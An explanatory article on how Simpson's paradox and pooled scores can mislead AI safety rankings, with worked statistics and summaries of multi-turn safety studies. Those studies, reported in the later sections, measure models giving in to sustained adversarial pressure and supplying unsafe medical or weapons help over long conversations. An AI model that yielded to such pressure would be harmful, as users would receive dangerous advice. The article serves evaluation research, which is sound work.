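# Simpson's paradox and aggregation bias in AI safety evaluation

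## What Simpson's paradox is and how safety scores are pooled

Simpson's paradox occurs when one option does better than another within every group but worse when the groups are combined. Statisticians have known of it in some form since 1899, and most of the familiar examples come from medicine and the social sciences. It matters for AI safety because testers tend to summarise a model's behaviour in one number, such as the share of test cases in which it did something harmful, and that number usually combines results from quite different conditions, like short and long chats. Ranking models by this number can therefore place a model below one that is less safe in every condition.

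The standard real example is about kidney stones. In 1986 the urologist C. R. Charig and three colleagues compared the treatments that a group of London hospitals had used between 1972 and 1985. One was open surgery. Another was percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation in which the surgeon takes the stone out through a small incision. Each of these two groups had 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of them and the keyhole operation in 289, so the keyhole operation, which is also the gentler of the two, looked like the obvious choice. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, give the same patients split by the size of the stone, and the order turns round:

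| | Open surgery | Keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

This happens because open surgery got the harder cases. *Confounding* (Bottou, 2018) explains that doctors tried to avoid open surgery and its complications unless the stone was very large. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of the keyhole patients. Large stones lower the success rate by 18 to 20 points with either method, while the choice of operation changes it by only 4 to 6. The difference between the two totals therefore reflects the difficulty of the cases more than the choice of operation.

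Bottou cautions that stone size is the factor the researchers happened to record. An experienced surgeon's availability could also have affected both the choice of operation and its result, and nobody can tell from these counts whether splitting them by surgeon would reverse the order again. Medical statisticians call this kind of distortion confounding. Julious and Mullee (1994) used the kidney data to discuss it in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, and Charig (1995), in a letter with the same title, quoted their view that the paradox is an extreme case of confounding.

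The people usually credited with Simpson's paradox did not all describe the same thing. Karl Pearson and his co-authors came first, in 1899. According to the web page *Simpson paradox*, Pearson found almost no correlation between skull length and breadth among men (0.087) or among women (-0.042), but a correlation of 0.197 when he pooled the sexes. In 1903 the statistician Udny Yule, in *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*, advised testing any association again within subgroups. Some people had argued that vaccination only seemed to protect against smallpox, because the upper classes had both more vaccination and better sanitation. Yule proposed checking whether the association held among people who all lived in sanitary conditions, or who all lived in insanitary ones. Edward Simpson's 1951 paper described an invented trial of 52 patients in which a treatment helped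 both men and women but made no difference overall. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, points out that Pearson, Yule and Simpson all reported associations that disappear, and credits the first full reversal to Cohen and Nagel in 1934. The name dates from 1972, when the mathematician Colin Blyth showed that the pooled comparison can go in the opposite direction from the comparison in every subgroup and asked how extreme the contrast can get.

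In Simpson's own example, half of the 40 treated patients died, and so did half of the 12 untreated ones. But among men, 38% of the treated died compared with 43% of the untreated, and among women, 56% compared with 60%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) explains that the benefit disappears in the combined data because women had the lower recovery rate and made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated. Nickerson and Brown call this the weak form of the paradox. The kidney data show the strong form, the one most people now have in mind.

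The strong form can also occur with more than two groups. Nickerson and Brown cite flight records in which America West was more punctual overall, but Alaska Airlines was more punctual in each of five cities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the fatality rate among known cases was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

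### From test cases to a ranking

A safety evaluation, like a surgical record, consists of cases, their outcomes and a count. A test case may be a single request, such as one for instructions to make a poison, or a scripted conversation of many turns. It may also be a task in a simulated computer system where the model can send email, edit files or run code, and some of the available actions would do damage. The tester runs the model on each case and keeps the transcript.

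A judge then marks each result safe or unsafe. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule (such as checking whether the model ran the command that deletes the database), or a second language model with written instructions on what counts as a violation. The tester divides the number of unsafe results by the number of cases to get the unsafe rate, so 30 unsafe results in 600 cases give a rate of 5%. The tester does the same for several models and ranks them from the lowest rate to the highest. Readers who want to know which model is safest may look at little besides this ranking.

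Some evaluations grade harm on a scale or run each case several times, and some publish the share of safe results, so that higher is better. The problem is the same in all of them, because the tester drops the label for each case's test condition when dividing, much as the hospital totals left out stone size.

Five kinds of condition commonly go into one safety score:

- Conversation length. A model that refuses a request in the first message may give way after twenty messages of pressure, and a test set may hold both sorts of case.
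- Tools. In a plain chat the worst outcome is harmful text. With tools the model can carry out the harmful act, and the judge has to look at actions as well as words.
- The system prompt, which is the standing instruction that a model reads before the user's first message. The same question about medicines can get different answers from a model with instructions to tutor children and from one with instructions to assist pharmacists.
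- Harm category, such as fraud, self-harm or weapons. The number of cases in each category depends on what the builders of the test set chose to write or collect, and need not match how often the category comes up in use or how bad the harm would be.
- Answer format. Ticking an option in a multiple-choice question about a dangerous request is a different act from writing a free answer to it.

These conditions overlap. One test case can be a long conversation about fraud that involves tools, and a tester who splits the results by length has still pooled every other condition. Bottou's worry about the surgeons applies here too. In *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*, Dai and Wang (2025) prove that, for any number of factors, one can construct data in which the comparison flips each time another factor is added. In their worked example, the first option leads by 80% to 60%,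 and the order then reverses three times as they add three factors in turn. The proof shows only that such data can exist, but it means that even after a sensible split by length, a further split by tool use could reverse the order.

### Terms

A *context* is a condition under which someone tests or uses a model, such as long conversations or tasks with tools. The *context mix* is the share of a model's test cases, or of its real uses, that falls in each context. The *unsafe rate* is the share of cases in which the model's behavior is unsafe by the evaluation's criteria, so lower is better. A *pooled score* is computed over all the cases, and a *within-context score* over only the cases in one context.

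If the 5% model above had 5 unsafe results in 500 short conversations and 25 in 100 long ones, its within-context scores would be 1% and 25%. A company that plans to use the model for long conversations and expects 5% would underestimate the unsafe rate by a factor of five. *Aggregation bias* is the general name for the error of reading a pooled score as if it held in each context or for a different mix of contexts. It can occur with only one model and without a reversal.

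Aggregation bias can make two models appear to differ in safety even when they are equally safe in every context. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, gives a similar example from a hospital. A disease kills 30% of male patients and 60% of female patients, and the hospital tries a new treatment on 80 of its 100 men and 40 of its 100 women. If the treatment has no effect, 40% of the treated patients die, compared with 52.5% of the untreated. A report that leaves out the patients' sex makes the treatment look effective, because most of the treated patients were men and most of the untreated were women. The pooled scores of two equally safe models can differ by that much for the same reason.

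In a *Simpson reversal*, one model is better in every context, but the other has the better pooled score. The kidney counts provide an example if we treat failed operations as unsafe results. Suppose model A is unsafe in 6 of 87 short conversations and 71 of 263 long ones, and model B is unsafe in 36 of 270 short conversations and 25 of 80 long ones. Model A is safer at both lengths (7% against 13% for short conversations, and 27% against 31% for long ones), but model B has the better pooled score, 17% against 22%.

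In a *weight-dependent ranking*, by contrast, each model is better in some context, so the pooled order depends on how much each context counts. Suppose model C is unsafe in 2% of short conversations and 20% of long ones, and model D in 5% and 10%. C has the lower pooled unsafe rate if 90% of conversations are short (3.8% against 5.5%), but D does if half are short (7.5% against 11%).

Only the comparison between A and B is an example of Simpson's paradox. Model A is the safer choice for any mix of short and long conversations, as long as the models do not themselves change the mix, so a pooled ranking that puts B first is misleading. The safer choice between C and D depends on the mix. Each pooled ranking is correct for its own mix, so the reader needs to know which mix resembles the intended use.

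A Simpson reversal can occur only when the models have different mixes of contexts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when the mixes match, an order that holds in every group also holds in the total. A benchmark that runs every model on the same cases and counts every result therefore can't produce a reversal. A reversal can occur when someone compares scores that two developers obtained on their own test sets, drops crashed runs when one model's long runs crash more often, or works from records of real use, where people bring different jobs to different models. Weight-dependent rankings can occur even when every model runs on the same cases, because whoever chose the cases also chose the weights.

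It is hard to say how often full reversals happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 2009 simulations by Pavlides and Perlman that put the chance at no more than about 3% in randomly generated tables, but notes that this figure depends on assumptions about how the data arise. It may not apply to the medical data or to AI evaluations, because doctors did not assign operations at random and users do not choose models at random.

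A *standardised score* averages the within-context scores using the same stated weights for every model. With equal weight on small and large stones, open surgery scores 83% and the keyhole operation 78%, whereas the pooled scores are almost exactly the reverse, at 78% and 83%. Standardising removes a Simpson reversal. It cannot settle a ranking that depends on the weights, because somebody still has to choose them, but it does let readers see which weights were chosen.

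A *confounder* is a factor that affects both which model gets a case and how likely an unsafe result is, as stone size affected both the choice of operation and its success. A *mediator* is a factor that the model influences and that affects the result. Conversation length can be a confounder, if users take their long jobs to one model in particular, or a mediator, if a model lengthens its conversations by asking a lot of questions.

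## The arithmetic of a reversed ranking

A pooled unsafe rate is a weighted average of the within-context rates, and the weights are the model's context mix. Suppose a model has n₁ short conversations and n₂ long ones, and u₁ of the short ones and u₂ of the long ones end in an unsafe result. Its pooled rate is (u₁ + u₂) / (n₁ + n₂). Multiplying each within-context rate by that context's share of the conversations, and adding the products, gives the same number:

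pooled rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

Here r₁ = u₁/n₁ is the unsafe rate in short conversations and w₁ = n₁/(n₁ + n₂) is the share of conversations that are short, while r₂ and w₂ are the same quantities for long conversations. Each additional context adds another product, and the shares add up to 1. According to *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014), Blyth used this formula in 1972 to explain reversals, pointing out that each side of the comparison has its own weights.

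The following example is invented, and its models A and B replace the ones built from the kidney-stone counts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 4 unsafe of 400 (1%) | 18 unsafe of 900 (2%) |
| Long conversations | 60 unsafe of 600 (10%) | 12 unsafe of 100 (12%) |
| All conversations | 64 unsafe of 1,000 (6.4%) | 30 unsafe of 1,000 (3.0%) |

The weighted sum for A is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 0.4% + 6.0% = 6.4%. The sum for B is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 1.8% + 1.2% = 3.0%. Nearly all of A's pooled rate comes from long conversations, which make up 60% of A's cases but only 10% of B's. Someone who saw only the bottom row would choose B, even though its unsafe rate is twice A's in short conversations and one fifth higher in long ones.

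*Correlation and Simpson Conversion in 2 × 2 × 2 Contingency Tables* (Linusson and Stamps, 2018) describes a well-known way to draw this. Each model's results in each context become an arrow that runs right by the number of safe results and up by the number of unsafe ones, so a steeper arrow means a higher unsafe rate. A's arrow is flatter than B's for both short and long conversations. The pooled result for each model is the line from start to finish when its two arrows are placed end to end. A's line is steeper than B's because A's steep arrow is longer than its flat one, while B's steep arrow is much shorter than its flat one.

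### When both models have the same mix

Two models with the same context mix cannot produce a Simpson reversal. Call A's within-context rates a₁, a₂ and so on, call B's b₁, b₂ and so on, and let both models have the shares w₁, w₂ and so on. Subtracting one weighted sum from the other gives

pooled A − pooled B = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

If A is safer in every context, every bracket is negative. No share is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is negative and A has the lower pooled rate. This holds for any number of contexts. In the example, the pooled rates would be 6.4% for A and 8.0% for B if both models had A's mix, and 1.9% for A and 3.0% for B if both had B's.

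Only the proportions have to match. A tester can run B on ten times as many conversations as A, provided the same share of each set is long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that random sampling from one population makes the proportions approximately equal when the samples are large.

With a shared mix, the same subtraction makes the pooled gap a weighted average of the within-context gaps, so it must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. For example, A leads B by 1 point in short conversations and by 2 points in long ones, and by 1.6 points overall when both are scored on A's mix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1987 result by Good and Mittal that, with equal mixes, this limit holds for the difference and the ratio of two rates but not for the odds ratio. The proof above requires a score that is an average over cases, and it fails for some other measures,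 such as the pooled AUROC, which describes how well a detector tells bad cases from good ones.

### When the mixes differ

With different mixes, a reversal is possible only if the safer model's rate in its worst context is higher than the other model's rate in its best context. An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it or smaller than the smallest. A's pooled rate is therefore at most A's worst rate, and B's pooled rate is at least B's best rate. If A pools worse than B even though A is safer everywhere, then

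A's worst rate ≥ A's pooled rate > B's pooled rate ≥ B's best rate

and so A's worst rate exceeds B's best. In the example these are 10% and 2%. If A's rate in long conversations were 1.5%, A could not pool above 1.5% and B could not pool below 2%, so no pair of mixes could reverse them. A reader who has the within-context scores can make this check without knowing anything about the mixes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Yashaswini Mittal with the converse, that whenever the rates overlap in this way, some choice of group sizes will produce a reversal. For example, if nearly all of A's conversations are long and nearly all of B's are short, A's pooled rate approaches 10% and B's approaches 2%.

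For a reversal across two contexts, both rates in the easier context must be below both rates in the harder one. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan, 2024) also gives this ordering as a necessary condition. In the example, the rates from lowest to highest are A short (1%), B short (2%), A long (10%) and B long (12%). The ordering implies that each option must have different rates in the two contexts, which *Simpson's Paradox: A Singularity of Statistical and Inductive Inference* (Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay, 2021) proves separately. So a model that is equally safe at every conversation length cannot be either of the two models in a reversal by length.

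Linusson and Stamps use the House of Representatives vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as their example of a reversed ranking. In the southern states, no Republicans and 9% of Democrats voted for the bill. In the northern states, 85% of Republicans and 95% of Democrats did. Democrats were more likely to support the bill in both regions, yet overall 80% of Republicans and only 63% of Democrats voted for it. The ranking reversed because region made a difference of about 85 points and party a difference of about 10, and 91 of the 243 Democrats who voted were southerners, compared with 11 of the 172 Republicans.

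With two contexts, a reversal also requires the safer model to have a larger share of its conversations in the harder one. Suppose A, the safer model, had no larger a share of long conversations than B. Because A does worse in long conversations than in short ones, giving it B's mix would raise its pooled rate or leave it unchanged. A's rate on B's mix is still lower than B's, so its original pooled rate must also have been lower, and the ranking would not reverse.

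The ranking can reverse with a much smaller difference in mix than the table shows. If p is the share of A's conversations that are long and q is the share of B's, A's pooled rate is (1 + 9p)% and B's is (2 + 10q)%. When q is 10%, B's pooled rate is 3.0%, and A matches it when about 22% of its conversations are long. When q is 80% or more, B's pooled rate is at least 10%, and A's cannot exceed it with any mix.

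Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan also require one option to have more than half of its cases in a given group and the other to have fewer than half. This condition is too strict. If 30% of A's conversations and 10% of B's are long, both shares are below half, but A's pooled rate is still worse, at 3.7% against 3.0%.

Different mixes can also distort a comparison without reversing it, and a reader has less reason to notice. If the mixes in the table are swapped, so that 10% of A's conversations and 60% of B's are long, A's pooled rate is 1.9% and B's is 8.0%. The ranking is correct, but A appears to lead by 6.1 points when its lead is never more than 2 points in either context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "amalgamation paradox" for cases where the overall difference falls outside the range of the subgroup differences. A developer whose model is safer can therefore overstate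 the model's advantage by testing it on easier cases.

### Where a weight-dependent ranking flips

Which of the earlier models C and D has the lower pooled unsafe rate depends on the mix of short and long conversations, which is the same for both. C is unsafe in 2% of short conversations and 20% of long ones, and D in 5% and 10%. If w is the share of long conversations, the pooled rate is 2 + 18w percent for C and 5 + 5w percent for D. The two rates are equal when w = 3/13, or about 23%. C is the safer choice below that share of long conversations, and D above it.

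For any two such models the calculation is the same. C's pooled rate is c₁(1 − w) + c₂w and D's is d₁(1 − w) + d₂w. Setting them equal and solving for w gives the flip point:

w = (d₁ − c₁) / [(d₁ − c₁) + (c₂ − d₂)]

The numerator is C's lead in short conversations, 3 points, and the denominator is that lead plus D's lead in long conversations, 3 + 10. The larger D's lead in long conversations, the smaller the share of them needed to put D ahead. For A and B, the formula gives w = 1 / (1 − 2) = −1, which is not a possible share. Their lines therefore do not cross between 0 and 100%, which agrees with the argument for equal mixes.

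A company that knows roughly how many of its conversations will be long can compare that share with the 23% flip point. It should allow for error in the measured rates, which can move the flip point a lot. If C's true rate in long conversations were 15% instead of 20%, D's lead there would fall to 5 points and the flip point would rise to about 38%. For a company with 30% long conversations, the better choice would then change from D to C.

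With three contexts there is no longer a single flip point. Suppose C is also 1 point safer than D in tasks with tools. C is then safer overall if 3 times the share of short conversations plus the share of tool tasks is more than 10 times the share of long conversations. If 20% of the total is long conversations, C leads when short conversations make up more than 60% of the total, and D leads when they make up less. A reader who knows only the share of long conversations therefore can't tell which model is safer overall without also knowing how the rest is split between short conversations and tool tasks.

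### Why a larger sample does not help

Statisticians usually test the difference between two rates by dividing it by its standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance would produce. They commonly treat a ratio above about 2 as significant. The pooled gap between A and B is 3.4 points with a standard error of 0.95, so the ratio is 3.6. If the two pooled rates were equal, a gap this large would turn up about once in 3,000 tries.

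The within-context gaps are much less certain:

| Comparison | Observed gap | Gap in standard errors, 2,000 conversations | Gap in standard errors, 40,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | A safer by 1 point | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Long conversations | A safer by 2 points | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| All conversations | B safer by 3.4 points | 3.6 | 16.1 |

With 2,000 conversations, only the misleading comparison is significant. Howard (1998), in *The 2 × 2 Table*, notes that the significance level of the ordinary chi-square test, which is equivalent to the test used here, can also serve as an estimate of the probability that one rate is higher than the other, under a conventional neutral prior (the Jeffreys prior). On that reading, the probability that A's pooled rate is higher than B's is above 99.9%. The probability that A is safer is about 90% in short conversations and about 73% in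 long ones. Multiplying these two gives a probability of about 66% that A is safer in both contexts, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that B is at least as safe as A in one or both. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan note in a footnote that, in finite data, comparisons within groups are less reliable because they use fewer cases.

The last column of the table assumes twenty times as much data with the same rates and mixes. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so all three results become clearer. A's advantage within each context is now significant, but so is B's pooled advantage, and by a far wider margin. If a tester publishes only pooled scores, running more cases will narrow the error bars and make the tester more confident in the wrong order.

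The test correctly indicates that A would again show more unsafe results in another sample with the same two mixes. Notes on the paradox from the University of Waterloo discuss it in terms of whole populations because sampling error is an additional problem, and removing that error leaves the reversal in place.

New data with a different mix can make a reversal disappear. Suppose the tester runs B on 900 more long conversations and its unsafe rate on them is the usual 12%. B now has 138 unsafe results in 1,900 conversations, a pooled rate of 7.3%, so A has the lower rate again at 6.4%. If the tester then runs A on 4,000 more long conversations at its usual 10%, A's pooled rate rises to 9.3% and the reversal returns. Neither model's behaviour has changed. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay construct a growing dataset in which a reversal keeps appearing and disappearing, which proves that this can continue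 without end. A leaderboard that adds user conversations every week could change its order in the same way.

### How often reversals arise by chance

Estimates of how often a ranking reverses usually come from random tables. A table for two models, two contexts and two results has eight cells. A simulation, such as those by Pavlides and Perlman, fills the cells with random proportions that add up to 1, then checks for a reversal. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan report a frequency of about 1.66% if every possible set of proportions is equally likely. The mathematician Petros Hadjicostas proved that the exact value is 1 in 60.

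How often a random table shows a reversal depends on the distribution it is drawn from. Under the Jeffreys prior, which makes very small proportions more likely, the frequency is 2.67%. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan prefer a distribution that favors very small proportions even more, and they found reversals in 4.29% of ten million simulated tables. The ceiling of about 3% from the earlier simulations therefore holds only for the distributions used in them. Hadjicostas (1998), in *The Asymptotic Proportion of Subdivisions of a 2×2 Table*, kept the pooled table fixed and considered all the ways to divide it in two. For large tables, up to 1 in 12 of these divisions can produce a reversal.

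These figures are a poor guide to how often reversals occur in a real evaluation. If both models run on the same cases and every result counts, grouping the cases by any of their properties can't produce a reversal. If the models run on different mixes of cases, reversals can be far more common than 1 in 60. For example, if A and B keep their within-context rates from the example above, and each model's share of long conversations is drawn independently, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely, a reversal occurs in about 36% of draws. For two models that are almost equally safe within each context, but much less safe in long conversations than in short ones, the figure approaches 50%.

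The chance of finding a reversal also grows with the number of splits tried. A tester may have labels for length, language, topic, tool use and much else. Even if each split had only a 1 in 60 chance of reversing the ranking, someone who tried 20 unrelated ones would have a 29% chance of finding at least one reversal. Dai and Wang show that for any two unequal pooled rates (other than 0 and 100%), one can construct a split that reverses them. In their example, the pooled rates are 80% and 60%. After the first split, the option with the higher pooled rate has the lower success rate in both groups, 20% against 35% in the harder group and 89% against 94% in the easier one. This happens because only 13% of its cases are in the harder group, compared with 58% of the other option's. Such a split need not correspond to anything that a tester could record or would care about, so its existence is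 not evidence against the ranking. A reversal counts against the ranking only if the split matters for some other reason.

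## Pooling short and long conversations

Splitting results by conversation length is important in its own right, because models tend to become less safe as a conversation goes on, and people have longer conversations with some models than with others. Most multi-turn safety tests stop after three to ten turns. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed conversations for 51 replies. Safety fell steeply for all three models they tested, and two of the models swapped places in the safety ranking as the conversations went on.

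### Three models under sustained pressure

The models were Llama-3.2-3B from Meta, GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI and Gemma-4-26B from Google. All three are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, either for medical guidance that should come from a professional or for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the tested model then played a user who kept pursuing the same goal. Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

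Salmani and Lewis measure conversation length by depth, which counts messages from both sides. The opening request is at depth 0, the model's replies are at odd depths, and the simulated user's messages are at even depths. Depth 11 is therefore the model's sixth reply, and depth 101 is its 51st.

The first experiment used complete trees of possible conversations. The model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two answers to each of those, and both sides kept branching until the tree had 2,048 replies at depth 11. Each model and request had ten trees, each with a different random seed. Because a tree doubles in size with every message, the trees could not go much deeper. The second experiment instead sampled unbranched conversations up to depth 101, with 2,500 for each model and request. The table combines the results of both experiments and shows the share of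 safe replies, so higher is better.

| Request | Model | First reply | Depth 11 (complete trees) | Depth 101 (sampled conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-OSS-20B | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Medical | Gemma-4-26B | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Weapons | GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Weapons | Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Weapons | Gemma-4-26B | 100% | 52% | 36% |

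On the medical request, Llama leads GPT-OSS at the first reply but trails it at depth 11, and trails by more at depth 101. On the weapons request, the two tie at the first reply, and Llama leads at both later depths. Averaged over the two requests, they tie at 33% at depth 101, although GPT-OSS leads by six points on the medical request and Llama leads by six on the weapons request. Gemma never leads either model, so no choice of weights could put it first.

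Whether Llama or GPT-OSS comes out ahead on the medical request depends on how much weight long conversations get. If a tester pooled only first replies and replies at depth 101, Llama would be ahead until the depth-101 replies made up 62.5% of the total, according to the flip-point formula.

That calculation treats the measured rates as exact, but the first-reply rates are probably very imprecise. A complete tree contains only two first replies, so a rate of 90% across ten trees would mean 18 safe replies out of 20. The results for the long conversations repeat the same first-reply figures. If two equally safe models produced two unsafe replies between them, both would come from the same model about half the time. There is much more data at depth 101, but conversations from the same seed may resemble each other. The six-point gap on the medical request is about five standard errors if all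 2,500 conversations are independent, and less than one if the 50 conversations from each seed all turn out the same way.

The simulated user also differed between models. Salmani and Lewis ran it on the tested model's own weights so that neither side would be more capable than the other. As a result, Llama faced a user with 3 billion parameters and Gemma faced one with 26 billion. Gemma's lower score could mean that it gives in more easily, or that its user was better at pressing the request.

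Salmani and Lewis describe their work as a proof of concept and say they do not aim to rank the models. They used only two requests and one automatic judge, and left checks by other classifiers or by people to later work. They also note that the judge may rate a reply more harshly after a hostile conversation.

Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone causes the decline in safety. As a conversation grows, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies accumulate together. In one comparison, the share of the simulated user's messages that Llama Guard labelled safe generally rose, staying near or above half after depth 30 to 40, while the model's replies kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that a model's earlier concessions make later ones more likely. They add that Llama Guard can label a message safe even when it indirectly pursues the harmful goal.

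### Tests that give every model the same user

Other recent studies control the user better, which makes their rankings easier to interpret. The rates below are again unsafe rates, so lower is better.

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, scripted the user's side of 500 three-turn conversations. In each, a user with a serious illness announces a plan to treat it without a doctor, asks for guidance on medication, and then returns to the subject twice in different words. Eight models received the same user messages, although each also saw its own earlier replies. GPT-4o judged a reply unsafe if it gave practical help with the plan, such as recommending a drug or a dose. Its labels matched those of two physicians on 94.3% of the 1,200 replies the physicians checked. Across the models, the unsafe rate was 26.4% for first replies, 63.0% for second replies and 53.1% for third replies.

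*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as AI companions, such as a friend or romantic partner. Each of its 1,300 settings had a user, a companion character and a harmful behavior to test for. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user for all ten models and tried to draw out that behavior. Separate conversations were generated with one, three, five and seven turns, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the behavior occurred anywhere in each one. The average unsafe rate rose from 9.8% for one turn to 19.7% for three, 25.1% for five and 28.1% for seven.

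*SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models that accept images as well as text. The researchers collected 2,000 harmful queries, each with an image, and turned every query into scripted dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human labels on 89% of a sample. All 17 models had higher unsafe rates in eight-turn dialogues than on single queries.

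In all three studies, some pairs of models switch order between the shortest and the longest test. The table shows one such pair from each study, and the last column counts how many of all possible pairs switch.

| Study | Pair of models | Unsafe rate, shortest test | Unsafe rate, longest test | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamil and Schmitt | Gemini 2.5 Pro / Llama 4 Maverick | 25.8% / 55.0% (first reply) | 97.2% / 90.6% (any of three replies) | 3 of 28 |
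| Liao and colleagues | MiniMax-M3 / Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.6% / 3.5% (one turn) | 18.5% / 8.1% (seven turns) | 6 of 45 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4o / Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.4% / 17.5% (one query) | 50.8% / 42.8% (eight turns) | 34 of 136 |

The first pair is the clearest case of a ranking that depends on the weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro is much better than Llama 4 Maverick at refusing the first request, but worse once the user asks again. The user's messages were identical, and both gaps are far larger than chance would normally produce in 500 conversations.

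The reversal in the second pair is less certain. MiniMax-M3's lead in one-turn conversations is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it may not be safer there, whereas its deficit at seven turns is nearly eight standard errors. Still, the one-turn test barely separates two models whose unsafe rates differ by more than a factor of two at seven turns, so a short test may miss a large difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash also played the user, so in its own test it was talking to itself. Liao and colleagues left out conversations that Gemini's safety filter cut short. If the filter stopped more conversations with some models than with others, the models are no longer compared on quite the same mix of cases.

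The third pair shows that which model ranks as safer can depend on the summary used. GPT-4o drops from fifth place on single queries to eleventh on eight-turn dialogues, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rises from eighth to second. Each of the five lengths has the same number of test cases, so the pooled unsafe rate equals the plain average across lengths, which is 39.6% for GPT-4o and 32.5% for Gemini. Zhu and colleagues object that a single rate for the whole dataset ignores length. They propose a Safety Index that gives much more weight to failures in short dialogues and penalises models whose results are inconsistent across lengths. On this index, where higher is safer, GPT-4o scores 0.62 and Gemini 0.60.

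Most pairs of models in these studies keep the same order in short and long conversations, so a short test is still informative. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.73 between models' ranks on single requests and on continuing conversations. But GLM-4-32B moved from sixth place to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

Changes can be much larger when the test measures accuracy under pressure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, gave 17 models multiple-choice medical questions, first with all the options at once and then with the wrong options introduced one at a time. In the second version, a model had to choose the right answer and stick to it at every turn. On one set of questions, Qwen-3 32B fell from 70.2% correct to 5.9%, while the far smaller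 Qwen-2.5 1.5B rose from 38.0% to 48.7%. The test measured accuracy rather than refusal of harmful requests, so the result does not carry over directly to unsafe rates, but a wrong medical answer can also do harm.

Scores can fall late in a conversation without the content becoming more harmful. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) used one model to play a child aged 7 to 11 in five-turn conversations with each tested model. They scored replies from 1 to 5 on safe content, emotional support, age-appropriate language and other qualities. Several models' scores fell over the five turns, mainly because the models gave more generic refusals and less support. A test that only counted harmful replies would have missed much of that decline.

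The later turns of a test can also be harder than the early ones. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) attributes the drop in its multi-turn tests both to longer dialogues and to attacks that become stronger and better hidden as the dialogue proceeds. To measure the effect of length alone, a tester has to keep the difficulty of the requests constant.

### Counting turns or conversations

A log of conversations can give several unsafe rates, depending on what counts as one case. Suppose a model has 90 conversations of two turns with no unsafe turns, and 10 conversations of a hundred turns with 20 unsafe turns each. A turn here is one user message and the model's reply. There are three obvious ways to compute the rate:

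- Of the 1,180 turns, 200 are unsafe, which gives 16.9%.
- The unsafe share is 0% in 90 conversations and 20% in the other 10, so the average over conversations is 2%.
- Ten of the 100 conversations contain at least one unsafe turn, which gives 10%.

The first two figures differ because they weight long conversations differently. Long conversations are 10% of all conversations but 85% of all turns. A reader who is told that a tenth of the cases are long therefore cannot determine the context mix without also knowing whether a case is a turn or a conversation.

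This choice can reverse a ranking even when two models have conversations of the same lengths. Suppose a second model also has 90 short and 10 long conversations, and produces one unsafe turn in each long conversation and one in each of 10 short ones.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe turns | 16.9% | 1.7% |
| Average unsafe share per conversation | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| Conversations with any unsafe turn | 10% | 20% |

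The second model is far safer by the first measure but less safe by the other two. Its failures are spread thinly over many conversations, while the first model's are concentrated in a few.

The same thing happens in Jamil and Schmitt's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rates for the first, second and third replies are 25.8%, 91.2% and 86.4%, which average 67.8%. Llama 4 Maverick's are 55.0%, 83.4% and 83.4%, which average 73.9%. Gemini has the lower share of unsafe replies, but Llama has the lower share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply (90.6% against 97.2%), because its unsafe replies occur more often in the same conversations.

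The right unit depends on how the harm occurs. If one reply can do the damage, for instance by recommending a dangerous dose, the share of conversations with any unsafe reply is the most useful figure. Jamil and Schmitt found that 495 of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at the second reply were safe again at the third, but the user had already received the unsafe advice. Someone who judged only the final reply would count those conversations as safe. If each further unsafe reply adds to the harm, for instance by encouraging a user's delusion, the number of unsafe replies matters too. The average over conversations is useful when every conversation should count equally, regardless of length.

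*SaFeR-Steer* includes several of these measures: whether any turn was unsafe, whether the last turn was unsafe, and the estimated share of conversations that stay safe through turn eight.

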